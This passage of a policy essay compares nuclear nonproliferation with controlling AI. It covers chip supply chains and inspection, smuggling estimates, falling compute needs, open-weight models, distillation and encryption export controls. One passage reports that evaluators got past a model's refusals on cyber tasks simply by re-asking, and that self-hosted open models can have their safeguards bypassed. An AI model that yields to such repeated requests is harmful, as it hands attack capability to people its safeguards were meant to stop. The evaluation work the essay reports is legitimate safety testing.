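The third and fourth rows show that four events are too few to estimate the rate precisely. Even if the model is right, the usual 95 percent range for the underlying rate is about 1 to 10 acquisitions per 56 years. The rate may also have changed. No other country has acquired a bomb since North Korea tested one in 2006, but at the old rate there was still a 24 percent chance of 20 years without an acquisition.

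The last row drops the assumption that countries acquire bombs independently. Pakistan wanted a bomb partly because India had one, and Khan's network helped several countries at once, so acquisitions may come in clusters. Potter's research project on 13 countries found little evidence that one country's bomb would prompt others to build their own, even if Iran left the treaty. But a common cause, such as the United States withdrawing its protection from its allies, could affect many countries together.

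If acquisitions cluster, quiet periods are more likely than under the simple formula, but the average number of acquisitions stays the same. With 400 actors, half of the five-year periods would have none and the other half about seven each. A government that had seen only a quiet period might conclude that its policy was working.

To keep the original 70 percent chance with 400 actors, each would have to be ten times less likely to succeed. Weak demand kept the nuclear rate low, but if the 400 already wanted to do harm, keeping their rate low would depend almost entirely on the policy itself.

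## AI chips compared with fissile material

The first condition for nuclear denial was a physical input that nobody could copy, and advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent. Anyone can copy software at almost no cost, but a developer who wants a thousand more chips has to buy, rent or steal them.

Very few firms can supply AI chips. The American company Nvidia dominates their design. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the advanced ones, using machines that print circuits on silicon with extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes those machines. Baker considers this supply chain highly concentrated, whereas uranium and the equipment for processing it come from many places. Three or four governments could cut off most of the world's advanced chips, while the Nuclear Suppliers Group has to keep 48 members in agreement.

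The largest training runs are also expensive and hard to hide. Suppose a model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train, about 17 times as much as the imaginary model described earlier. At the same chip speed, finishing in 100 days would take about 29,000 chips. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, gives figures for one large purchase. They work out to about $17,700 for the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip that researchers often use as a unit. At that price, the chips would cost about half a billion dollars. With cooling, they would draw roughly 40 megawatts, as much as some 30,000 American homes.

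Electricity meters already record that kind of demand, and infrared cameras can detect the heat of an undeclared data centre. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that power use alone does not show whether a site is training AI or doing other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. No published study estimates how often inspectors relying on power use would raise false alarms. Still, a large data centre is visible to inspectors, unlike Iraq's calutrons.

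### Baker's case for inspecting chips

Baker considers a treaty that would set rules for very large training runs. Each advanced chip would contain a mechanism to help inspectors, such as a log of its activity that would reveal tampering. Inspectors would check that the chips were where their owners had declared them and that nobody had altered the mechanism. They could then use the logs to check the training itself.

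Governments would object that chip inspections expose secrets, cost too much and have no precedent. Baker answers each objection with a nuclear case that was at least as difficult. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missile bases were. Under a later treaty, American and Russian inspectors counted the warheads on a missile while a soft cover hid their design. The IAEA first inspected research reactors and only later every declared nuclear plant, so a system for chips could also start small.

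For the cost, he compares chip inspections with the IAEA's work in 2019 and 2020:

| | IAEA inspections | Chip inspections, by Baker's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | About 2,900 inspections a year | 100 to 1,000 large data centres of all kinds, and a small number of chip factories |
| Items checked each year | About 165,000, including seals | 58,000 to 580,000 |
| Loss to the world economy from interrupted work | 0.002 percent | 0.006 percent |

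Baker calls these calculations extremely rough. Some of his assumptions are cautious, such as allowing for 2.5 billion chips worldwide, far more than exist. But his table leaves out the cost of building the mechanism into every chip, and he assumes that inspectors can monitor chip factories without stopping production. The whole estimate also depends on a serious violation continuing to require many chips, which he puts at between 10,000 and 100,000 running for a year.

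### Counting chips

Random checks work as well for chips as for cans of plutonium. Suppose a company declares 100,000 chips and 1,000 of them are missing. Inspectors who ask to see about 230 chips chosen at random have a 90 percent chance of discovering that some are missing, according to the formula used for nuclear stores. If only 100 are missing, inspectors need to ask for about 2,300 to have the same chance.

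Chips should be easier to track than uranium in one respect, because inspectors could compare what a country declares with what the factories shipped. Nuclear material accounting covers only the material on a country's list, and Iraq's government wrote its own. Baker suggests putting instruments on the chip-making machines, watching the factory gates and tracking purchases of materials, so that a factory could not easily hide part of its output. Iraq could extract uranium from its own phosphate, but a country without an advanced chip factory could not secretly make its own advanced chips.

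But this accounting would start late. Epoch AI cites Nvidia's statement that by October 2025 it had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation. Somebody would have to find these chips to complete a register.

### What is ready and what is not

Ansari reviewed 20 ways of using hardware to monitor or enforce rules on AI and rated how close each is to working. The monitoring methods illustrate the range:

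| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | Usable now | Do not cover chips that a developer owns |
| Software that recognises AI training from power and network use | Usable now if the data centre cooperates | Nobody has tested it properly against disguised training |
| Identity checks on large customers | Near-term | A customer can split the work among several companies |
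| Power monitoring | Usable now for rough detection | Cannot identify AI training by itself |
| Counters inside the chip that measure compute | Needs research | No working prototype |

The recognition software identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy in tests, but a developer trying to evade a treaty would not behave like the developers in the test data.

Counters inside the chip would be the most useful for a treaty because they would measure what the treaty limits. The H100 already counts its operations, but engineers designed those counters for finding faults, and software can access them. A safer design would use a separate processor in a sealed enclosure to supervise everything that enters or leaves the chip. Nobody has published how much this would slow the chip down.

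Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If work started in 2026, that point would be reached between late 2031 and 2034. Ansari finds that the tools a treaty most needs are generally the least mature, and warns that chip-making may not stay as concentrated as it is now for much longer than it takes to develop them.

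However, Ansari also argues that the hardware only has to show evidence of tampering, as the IAEA's seals do, and need not make tampering impossible. This seems right for a treaty between governments, where other members can respond to a broken seal. Such evidence is less useful against a criminal group that has already disappeared with the chips.

Checking a chip's location is easier than checking what it computes. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes one popular method, in which a trusted server sends the chip a signal and the chip replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a server in Kuala Lumpur receives the reply within 10 milliseconds of sending its signal, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away and cannot be in mainland China. Researchers have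 demonstrated the method on H100s.

Nvidia has begun requiring some foreign cloud companies to verify the location of their chips with its own tool. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the tool covers more than 100,000 chips, or under 2 percent of the 7 million that Nvidia had shipped by October 2025. Congress may go further. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported in December 2026 that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act, which calls for location tracking, to the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed the bill.

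### Smuggled chips

Nuclear inspectors can learn a great deal from environmental samples, but Baker finds no obvious equivalent for AI. A chip emits no radiation, and inspectors could not learn what it had computed by wiping it with a cloth.

AI chips also have far more legitimate buyers than fissile material does. An order for a reprocessing plant is suspicious almost anywhere, but banks, hospitals and online shops all have good reasons to want AI chips, and a smuggler can pose as any of them.

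This seems to have happened in the largest case so far. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to send servers containing Nvidia chips to China. WTOP News' *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that a company in Southeast Asia ordered $2.5 billion worth of servers, and that at least $510 million worth allegedly went on to China. One of the three, a contractor, has pleaded guilty. According to the indictment, he helped set up dummy servers in December 2025 and lied to a US Commerce Department officer who came to inspect the real ones, which had already gone to China (The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*).

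So an inspector cannot just count the boxes, and must either open the server or have each chip authenticate itself, as in the location checks.

The best current estimate, from a study by Epoch AI, is that smugglers had brought chips with the computing power of about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure would be about a third of China's total AI computing power and about 3 percent of the world's.

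Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. The first starts with indictments and press investigations, which together allege that chips equivalent to nearly 300,000 H100s were smuggled. It then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gives a middle estimate of 530,000. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by the amount each one sells, which gives a middle estimate of 700,000.

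The two results are close, but each depends on a guess about what nobody has observed. The first method assumes that investigators have found about a quarter of the smuggling, with a range of 10 to 80 percent, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion. CNAS (2025), a study by a Washington think tank, had earlier estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024. Epoch AI's figure for that year is 169,000, but the two figures are not fully independent, because Epoch AI modelled its second method on the CNAS study.

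The low end of the range would be enough chips for ten simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, each lasting 100 days, if somebody could bring them together. The record at declared nuclear sites is far better, but the comparison is unfair because nobody inspects chips the way the IAEA inspects plutonium. Chips were smuggled despite export controls, but there was little checking afterwards, and Khan got round controls of that kind too.

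Penalties have not stopped the smuggling of chip technology to China. Fortune (2026) reports nearly $420 million in American penalties and forfeitures for such smuggling over 12 months. More than half came from one case, in which Applied Materials shipped chip-making equipment through a Korean subsidiary.

China may be able to get much of its supply legally. The US government approved the sale of 879,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. It is unclear how many the sellers shipped, and Nvidia says it has since stopped sending its H200s there. If all 879,000 had arrived, they would have added more computing power than Epoch AI's middle estimate of the amount smuggled up to the end of 2025.

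A company can also rent chips over the internet and use them without possessing them, which has no parallel with plutonium. Until recently, American rules generally allowed Chinese companies to rent chips abroad. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule to close this gap. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to send chips to any data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China and certain other countries. The limit is about 750 H100s (The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026)). To enforce the limit, data centres will have to find out who really owns their customers.

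### Whether anything in AI can be withheld like plutonium

Horowitz and Kahn think that the comparison with nuclear materials fails at this point. In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), they describe the nuclear system as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that outsiders need and cannot get elsewhere. Plutonium and enriched uranium meet this test. Chips come closest among the inputs to AI, but Horowitz and Kahn argue that they don't meet it, for several reasons:

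- Smugglers already move advanced chips on a large scale.
- The dominance of TSMC, ASML and Nvidia is temporary, and export controls give China a stronger reason to replace them.
- Better methods can make up for weaker chips.
- If freely available models are good enough for most purposes, including criminal ones, few people will need the best chips.

China's progress gives some support to the second point. The research firm SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, would be able to process 80,000 advanced wafers a month by 2027, up from 45,000 at the end of 2025. If SMIC used all its advanced capacity for Huawei's AI chips, it could make tens of millions of dies a year. But a die is a bare piece of silicon that needs fast memory and careful packaging before anyone can train a model on it. Huawei would also have to compete with SMIC's other customers for capacity.

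Supporters of chip controls can reply that chips need to be scarce only for training the most capable models. An attacker with a few hundred ordinary chips might train something like the leading models of several years ago. By then defenders would know what such models can do and would be using better ones.

Horowitz and Kahn unintentionally strengthen this reply by saying that even the oldest, crudest nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI depends on how good it is. If so, an attacker gains much less from an outdated model than a government gains from an outdated bomb, and a policy that only keeps attackers behind may be worth having.

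Whether scarcity at the frontier is enough depends on the danger. In computer security, the more advanced side has an advantage because it can find and repair a flaw before the other side discovers it. But a model that could guide an amateur through making a deadly virus would be just as dangerous five years later, when many more people could train one like it. Scarcity only postpones a fixed danger like this unless somebody uses the time to prepare a vaccine or some other defence.

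### Why the compute needed keeps falling

The amount of fissile material in a bomb has hardly changed since 1945. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, midway between the planning figures that the IAEA and the US Department of Energy use today. Below a certain mass, too many neutrons escape for the chain reaction to grow, and better engineering can reduce that mass only so far. Kemp may be right that enriching uranium has become easier, but inspectors still look for the same amount of material.

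The compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls every year because researchers find better ways to train models. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) argues for a worldwide limit on training compute but acknowledges that this progress would soon make any fixed limit out of date.

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every 8 months, with a 95 percent range of 5 to 14 months. That means the compute needed fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. The estimate covers models up to 2023, so it misses newer training methods, which may have made the fall faster.

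If a capability takes *C* FLOP today and the requirement falls by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years it takes

*C* / *g*^*t*

The following table starts from 10²⁶ FLOP and shows the position after four years, assuming that chips get no faster. The last column gives how many random checks inspectors would need for a 90 percent chance of noticing the missing chips in a register of 7 million.

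| Yearly fall in compute | Compute needed after four years | Chips needed to train in 100 days | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | 560 |
| 1.8 times | 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2,800 | 5,800 |
| 3 times | 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 360 | 45,000 |
| 6 times | 7.7 × 10²² FLOP | 22 | 700,000 |

If the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb also fell by a factor of three each year, the 8 kilograms that the IAEA treats as enough for one would shrink to 99 grams in four years. The roughly 90 grams that North Korea declared in 1992 would then have been almost enough.

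Baker's cost estimate has the same problem, because it assumes that a serious violation takes at least 10,000 chips. If 360 were enough, inspecting his hypothetical stock of 2.5 billion chips would take about 16 million checks, compared with at most 580,000 in his own calculation. If 22 were enough, a violator would need only three ordinary AI servers, and inspectors would have to search offices and university departments as well as large data centres.

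An outsider may be able to do less than these figures suggest. Companies keep many of their best methods secret, so an outsider may be a year or more behind. Some improvements may also help only in very large training runs, which would make them less useful to somebody with few chips. On the other hand, chips get faster, and the table doesn't account for that.

The same arithmetic shows how much time a chip control buys. An attacker who can use only *c* FLOP has to wait

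*t* = ln(*C*/*c*) / ln *g*

years before the capability comes within reach. Take a company that rents 750 H100s, the limit in the new American rule, and runs them for 100 days. It gets about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the requirement falls by 3 times a year, the company could reproduce today's 10²⁶ FLOP model in 3.3 years, and at 6 times a year in two. Making chips ten times harder for it to get would add 2.1 years at the slower rate and 1.3 at the faster one.

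That is a fairly long delay by nuclear standards, about as long as Stuxnet delayed Iran's program, by the higher estimates. But the government would have to make chips another ten times scarcer to gain the same amount of time again.

A regulator could instead keep lowering the threshold. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel revise it whenever a model reaches a given test score with less compute than before. The panel could act only after somebody had trained such a model and disclosed how. As the threshold fell, rules that at first covered only a few giant companies would eventually cover ordinary users such as small businesses.

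Existing compute thresholds may rise. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk. The compute behind the leading models has doubled about every six months, so the rule covers more models each year, and Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10²⁶. Raising it makes sense for supervising whichever models are currently the most advanced, but keeping a particular dangerous capability from attackers requires lowering it. Even a lower threshold would not stop an attacker who copied the finished weights, since they would not need to train a model.

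## Model weights compared with stolen weapon designs

Khan's stolen centrifuge designs still left Pakistan with more than a decade of work, and Libya never got far with similar ones.

Someone who steals the weights of an AI model has far less left to do than someone who steals a weapon design. The thief needs computers with enough memory, but software for running models is free and widely used, so an experienced engineer could probably have the model answering questions within days. This makes the theft closer to stealing a finished warhead than a drawing of one, and worse in that the thief can copy the file any number of times.

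A stolen weights file does not include the software AI companies build so that customers can have a model search the web, run programs and work on one task for hours. A thief would have to replace that software. The model also stays as it was when it was stolen, while the developer keeps training better ones.

*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) points out that other governments can fairly easily notice reactors, fuel and scientists crossing a border, but very little can stop a model from spreading once its developer has published it. Klyman and Piliero still see chips as a finite input needed both to train models and to run them. How much protection that gives depends on how many chips it takes to run a model.

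### What it takes to run a large model

The Chinese company Moonshot, for example, published Kimi K2.5 in January 2026. The model scores 148 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion weights but uses about 32 billion of them for each token, the piece of text that a model reads or writes in one step. Moonshot stores most of the weights in half a byte each, so the file takes up roughly 600 gigabytes.

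Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, holds 141 gigabytes. Five H200s could hold the model, and a standard server has eight, which leaves room for the text that users send. Such a server costs a few hundred thousand dollars to buy, or $32 an hour to rent if each chip rents for $4 an hour.

A single patient user doesn't need any AI chips. To write one token, the computer reads 32 billion weights, or about 16 gigabytes, from its memory. A workstation with enough ordinary memory, reading 500 gigabytes a second, could write at most 31 tokens a second and would probably write about 10, which is faster than most people read. But at that speed, writing a million tokens would take more than a day.

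Chips matter more for anyone who wants to run many copies at once. Each token takes about 6.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, so eight chips at the speed assumed earlier for training could in theory generate 50,000 tokens a second. In practice, chips that serve users spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, said in 2025 that each of its eight-chip servers generated about 14,800 tokens a second with a model that needs similar compute per token. The table assumes 12,500 tokens a second for each server and 50 for each copy of the model.

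| Copies working at once | Chips needed | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1, slowly | None | A workstation with a lot of memory |
| 250 | 8 | One server |
| 23,000 | 750 | The limit in the new American rule on renting chips to Chinese companies |
| 1 million | 32,000 | Slightly more than a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days |

So running a model involves a bottleneck like the nuclear one only for very large operations. Someone who wants a model's help with making a virus needs one copy, but attacking thousands of companies in the same week may take thousands of copies, and the attacker would have to buy or rent chips in quantities that a supplier could notice.

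The new American rule deals with quantities of this kind. It adds up the computing power of linked data centres, so an operator can't escape it by spreading chips over several buildings, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). But one server is only about 1 percent of the limit, so the rule would not cover it. Inspectors would be unlikely to find a missing server by sampling either. To have a 90 percent chance of noticing that eight chips were missing from a register of 7 million, they would have to check about 1.75 million.

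Many users will not run open models on their own servers, because hosting companies charge so little. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had models attempt a simulated attack on a corporate network, using up to 100 million tokens per attempt. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a full-length attempt at about $85 with two of Anthropic's closed models, $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A hosting company can close a customer's account, but nobody can cut off a person who has a private copy.

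The hardware requirement also falls over time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the leading models' performance within a year. These are different, smaller models that developers trained with better methods.

### How capability spreads without theft

Anyone can download Kimi K2.5 because Moonshot chose to publish its weights. The Chinese company Z.ai has done the same with its GLM models. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, thought GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. Its refusal training made it relatively hard to trick, but NIST (2026), CAISI's parent agency, warns that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's cyber tasks, but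 AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

Capability also spreads when a developer trains one model on the answers of another, which researchers call distillation. The developer sends a strong model a great many questions, records the answers and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. Suppose it collects a million answers of 5,000 tokens each, at $10 per million tokens. The 5 billion tokens cost $50,000. Training a model like Kimi K2.5 on them takes about

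6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (5 × 10⁹) ≈ 10²¹ FLOP,

whereas Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, about 6,000 times as much.

Distillation doesn't replace the original training, because the weaker model has to be quite capable already and learns only what the answers show. If the stronger model refuses to write attack software, its answers contain none to imitate. This may partly explain why Kimi K3, Moonshot's July 2026 model, was weak in that area. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the newest leading models, and The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible explanation.

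Distillation is a problem for any policy of supervised access, the AI counterpart of Article IV of the NPT. A country does not learn to enrich uranium by using the reactor fuel it buys, but an AI company's customers can use the answers they buy to train a rival model. Companies can forbid this in their terms of service, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Export Controls and AI-Output Rules Pressure Chinese AI Developers* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have tightened their limits. A company that breaks these terms may lose its account or face a lawsuit, but it can be hard to distinguish from a customer who has many questions.

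### How far open models are behind

Several organisations have measured how long it takes for open-weight models to match what the best closed ones could already do:

| Who measured it | What they measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
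| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields, including cyber and mathematics | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2's overall capabilities | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 on cyber tests | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month lag comes from a test that favors open models. For each day from January to May 2026, Epoch took the best open model and found the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. When the open model had to score higher than the closed one, the lag grew to six months. The average gap between open and closed models was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

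Epoch AI also warns that it may be understating the gap, because open models tend to do worse on unpublished tests. For example, on the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, DeepSeek V4 Pro roughly matched American models about two months older. CAISI included unpublished tests and put it about eight months behind.

AISI's figure covers only cyber skills and combines two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it. In the simulated network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations. The simulated networks also have no defenders. In 2025, AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months.

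The next dangerous capability won't necessarily spread in four to seven months too. AISI says its result can't predict whether open models will repeat the large jump in cyber ability that it saw in two closed models in April 2026. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came close on some tests. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), GLM-5.3 beat the leading American models at finding known flaws but trailed two of them at exploiting real ones, and Z.ai at first gave access only to selected security partners. By October, Epoch AI listed it as the top open-weight model for cyber tasks. Epoch AI also reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

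Even a lag of eight months is much shorter than most of the nuclear delays. The freeze at Yongbyon lasted eight years, and only the lowest estimates of the delays from Stuxnet and the 2025 strikes on Iran are as short. Open releases also shorten the delay that chip controls can produce. By the earlier estimate, a company limited to 750 H100s would need two to three years to train a model as good as one that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. If the lag stays the same, the company could download one after waiting well under a year.

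AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can repair weaknesses first. A few months is realistic for repairs that only need a software update, but it is a short time to develop and distribute a vaccine.

### How well developers protect weights

The public has little reliable information about how well AI companies guard their weights, partly because a detailed account would help a thief. In 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but somebody posted the weights online about a week later. No theft of a leading closed model's weights seems to have been publicly confirmed, but a company might miss a theft or keep it secret.

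Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had strengthened its security against most attackers, though not against the most capable states. One measure limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which helps because the weights are such a large file. Outsiders have no equivalent of an IAEA inspection to check such claims.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, includes Toby Ord's study of how Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project. Ord concludes that the main ideas behind advanced AI would leak to rivals even under security as strict as at Los Alamos. The Soviet Union still had to build a reactor and make plutonium after its spies stole weapon designs, whereas a government that stole a model's weights would have almost nothing left to build.

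Open models trail the leading ones by only a short time, which limits what a thief gains by stealing weights. If an equally good model will be free to download in six months, stealing one today gives the thief a six-month lead. For the same reason, better security at the leading companies can't keep a capability from attackers for much longer than the lag, unless the developers of open models also withhold it. But security can still keep the capability from attackers during those months, when defenders may most need to be ahead.

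### Export controls on encryption

The United States tried once before to stop software from spreading. That software was for encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s, hardly anybody in the country outside the government had much use for encryption. That changed, according to *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, when academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely without first meeting to agree on a secret key, and computer networks gave businesses a reason to want encryption.

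The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, worried that it would no longer be able to read them. It failed to persuade the National Science Foundation to stop funding cryptography research. Congress held hearings after the press learned of a warning that a cryptography symposium would break the arms export rules. In 1979, the NSA tried talking to academics instead, and the two sides agreed on a limited security review of research papers.

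For the next two decades, the United States classed encryption products as munitions. Companies could not sell strong encryption abroad unless, for example, the product kept a spare key that the authorities could request. The strength of encryption depends largely on the length of the key. In the 1990s, companies could easily export software with 40-bit keys, which allow 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible keys. A computer that tests a million keys a second can try all of them in 13 days. The same computer would need about 10²⁵ years to try every 128-bit key.

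Strong encryption spread despite the export controls. In 1991, the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon turned up abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case. The controls did not stop the export of printed books, so PGP's supporters published its code on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages of a later version and rebuilt the program from them.

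By then, banks, hospitals and online shops needed secure connections, and American software companies were losing sales to foreign competitors without such restrictions. In 1996, a report from the National Academies concluded that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages. Legislation and court cases about free speech also weakened the controls, and the government removed most of them within a few years.

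Vermeer thinks the controls very likely limited the spread of strong encryption around the world. But determined people could still get it, and they were probably the ones who most worried the NSA. The controls also slowed the use of encryption inside the United States. Designers built weak "export-grade" options into common standards, and researchers were still finding security holes linked to them in 2015 and 2023.

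### Whether AI weights would go the same way

Once encryption code was public, the government could punish a few exporters and inconvenience ordinary companies, but it could not get the copies back. The same limits apply to model weights once they are published.

The encryption case is a poorer guide to whether governments could prevent publication. Strong encryption needed no special hardware, and a good programmer could write it from published mathematics, so the NSA had no small group of producers to deal with. Nobody could write the trillion weights of a model like Kimi K2.5 by hand. Only a developer with thousands of chips can produce a model near the frontier, and a government can regulate that developer before it publishes anything. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) similarly argues that export controls can work, but only at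 the right chokepoints.

The spread of encryption also posed no comparable risk of catastrophe. If the controls failed, the United States would lose intelligence, but ordinary people would be safer from criminals and spies. A government that believed a model could help someone cause an epidemic would have a much better reason to accept lost sales and angry companies. Strict controls on AI are therefore more likely to survive commercial pressure than those on encryption were, but a published file would be just as hard to recall.

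American courts might still object. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights are speech, but thinks any licensing system should include free-speech protections in case they are. Zimmermann's supporters could argue that programmers read code to learn from it. That argument is weaker for a list of numbers that nobody can read directly, although researchers study weights using other software.

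China has proposed controls that would apply before publication. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that China published draft export rules in October 2026 covering core technologies of models above certain thresholds, including 10²⁶ FLOP of training, two trillion weights or a place among the world's top ten. By Epoch AI's estimate, Kimi K2.5 used about a seventeenth of that compute, so the ranking test might cover more models than the compute test. Selling access over the internet would remain exempt. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that it is less clear what counts as exporting a model than as exporting a metal.

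On 12 June 2026, the United States went further and ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled them for everyone, as the journalist Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. The Commerce Department withdrew the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert. As with encryption, a rule aimed at foreigners also kept Americans from using the product. But the order could take effect within hours because Anthropic had kept the weights on computers it controlled. If Anthropic had published the weights, it could not have switched the models off.

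## Whether states and companies would accept AI denial

Anthropic obeyed the American order of June 2026, but a lasting denial policy would need many governments and companies to accept similar orders, including some that would lose money or power by complying. Most governments gave up the option of building nuclear weapons with little resistance, but they had little use for those weapons.

### What countries would have to give up

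Nuclear weapons offer a government security and prestige, but they are very expensive. Sweden and Switzerland dropped their plans because of the cost, according to Minval Politika's Russian translation of a September 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay. Countries can also do without civilian nuclear technology. Horowitz and Kahn write in AI Frontiers that nuclear power supplies less than 10 percent of the world's energy.

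Some writers call AI a general-purpose technology, meaning that nearly every part of an economy can use it, like electricity. A country without it would fall behind in medicine, banking and manufacturing, and its armed forces would lack AI tools for planning and maintenance as well as AI weapons. As a result, far more governments want AI than ever wanted the bomb, and they want it more strongly.

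This objection is weaker than it first appears, because a denial policy would withhold only unrestricted AI. A hospital can do its work with a model that refuses to help make a virus. A country whose citizens rent access from a foreign company would get most of the economic value, but it would depend on that company and on the government that regulates it. The June order lasted only 18 days, but it gave any foreign government that watched a reason to want its own model weights. Similarly, President Park wanted a nuclear option in the 1970s because he doubted that American protection would last.

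The value of AI also rises gradually with its quality, as Horowitz and Kahn argue, and this would make a treaty harder to write. Every non-nuclear member of the NPT makes the same promise. Negotiators of an AI treaty would have to choose a capability limit, and each government would probably want it set just above what its own companies could already do.

Horowitz and Kahn allow one possible exception: superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. It might give its first owner a lasting advantage, though they consider the idea ambiguous and unproven. If leaders came to believe in that advantage, the leading countries would have strong reasons to keep superintelligence from others and very little reason to accept limits themselves. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) starts from a milder belief, that AI can greatly increase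 a state's power. The title refers to limits that rival states would place on each other, so a government could agree with the paper and still want to keep powerful models from criminals.

### Whether AI has a line between peaceful and harmful use

Klyman and Piliero think nonproliferation had an easier task because nuclear technology has a clear boundary between civil and military use. A power station can run on fuel that is unsuitable for a bomb, and a country that buys its fuel abroad needs no enrichment or reprocessing plant. The United States has nuclear energy agreements with nearly 50 countries to try to prevent proliferation in this way. AI has no such boundary, because a system that helps a chemist find a new drug could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent, and one that writes a company's mass emails can also write disinformation.

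They are right about AI but make the boundary between peaceful and military uses of nuclear technology sound too sharp. They say that enriching uranium to bomb grade and reprocessing plutonium have no peaceful purpose, yet France reprocesses fuel from its power stations, and some research reactors still use highly enriched uranium. By the earlier calculation for Iran, enriching uranium for a power station also takes nearly three-quarters of the work needed to enrich it for a bomb.

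Röhrlich observes that states had to negotiate the nuclear boundary. The 2015 agreement with Iran, for example, limited uranium enrichment to 3.67 percent, though there is no physical threshold at that level.

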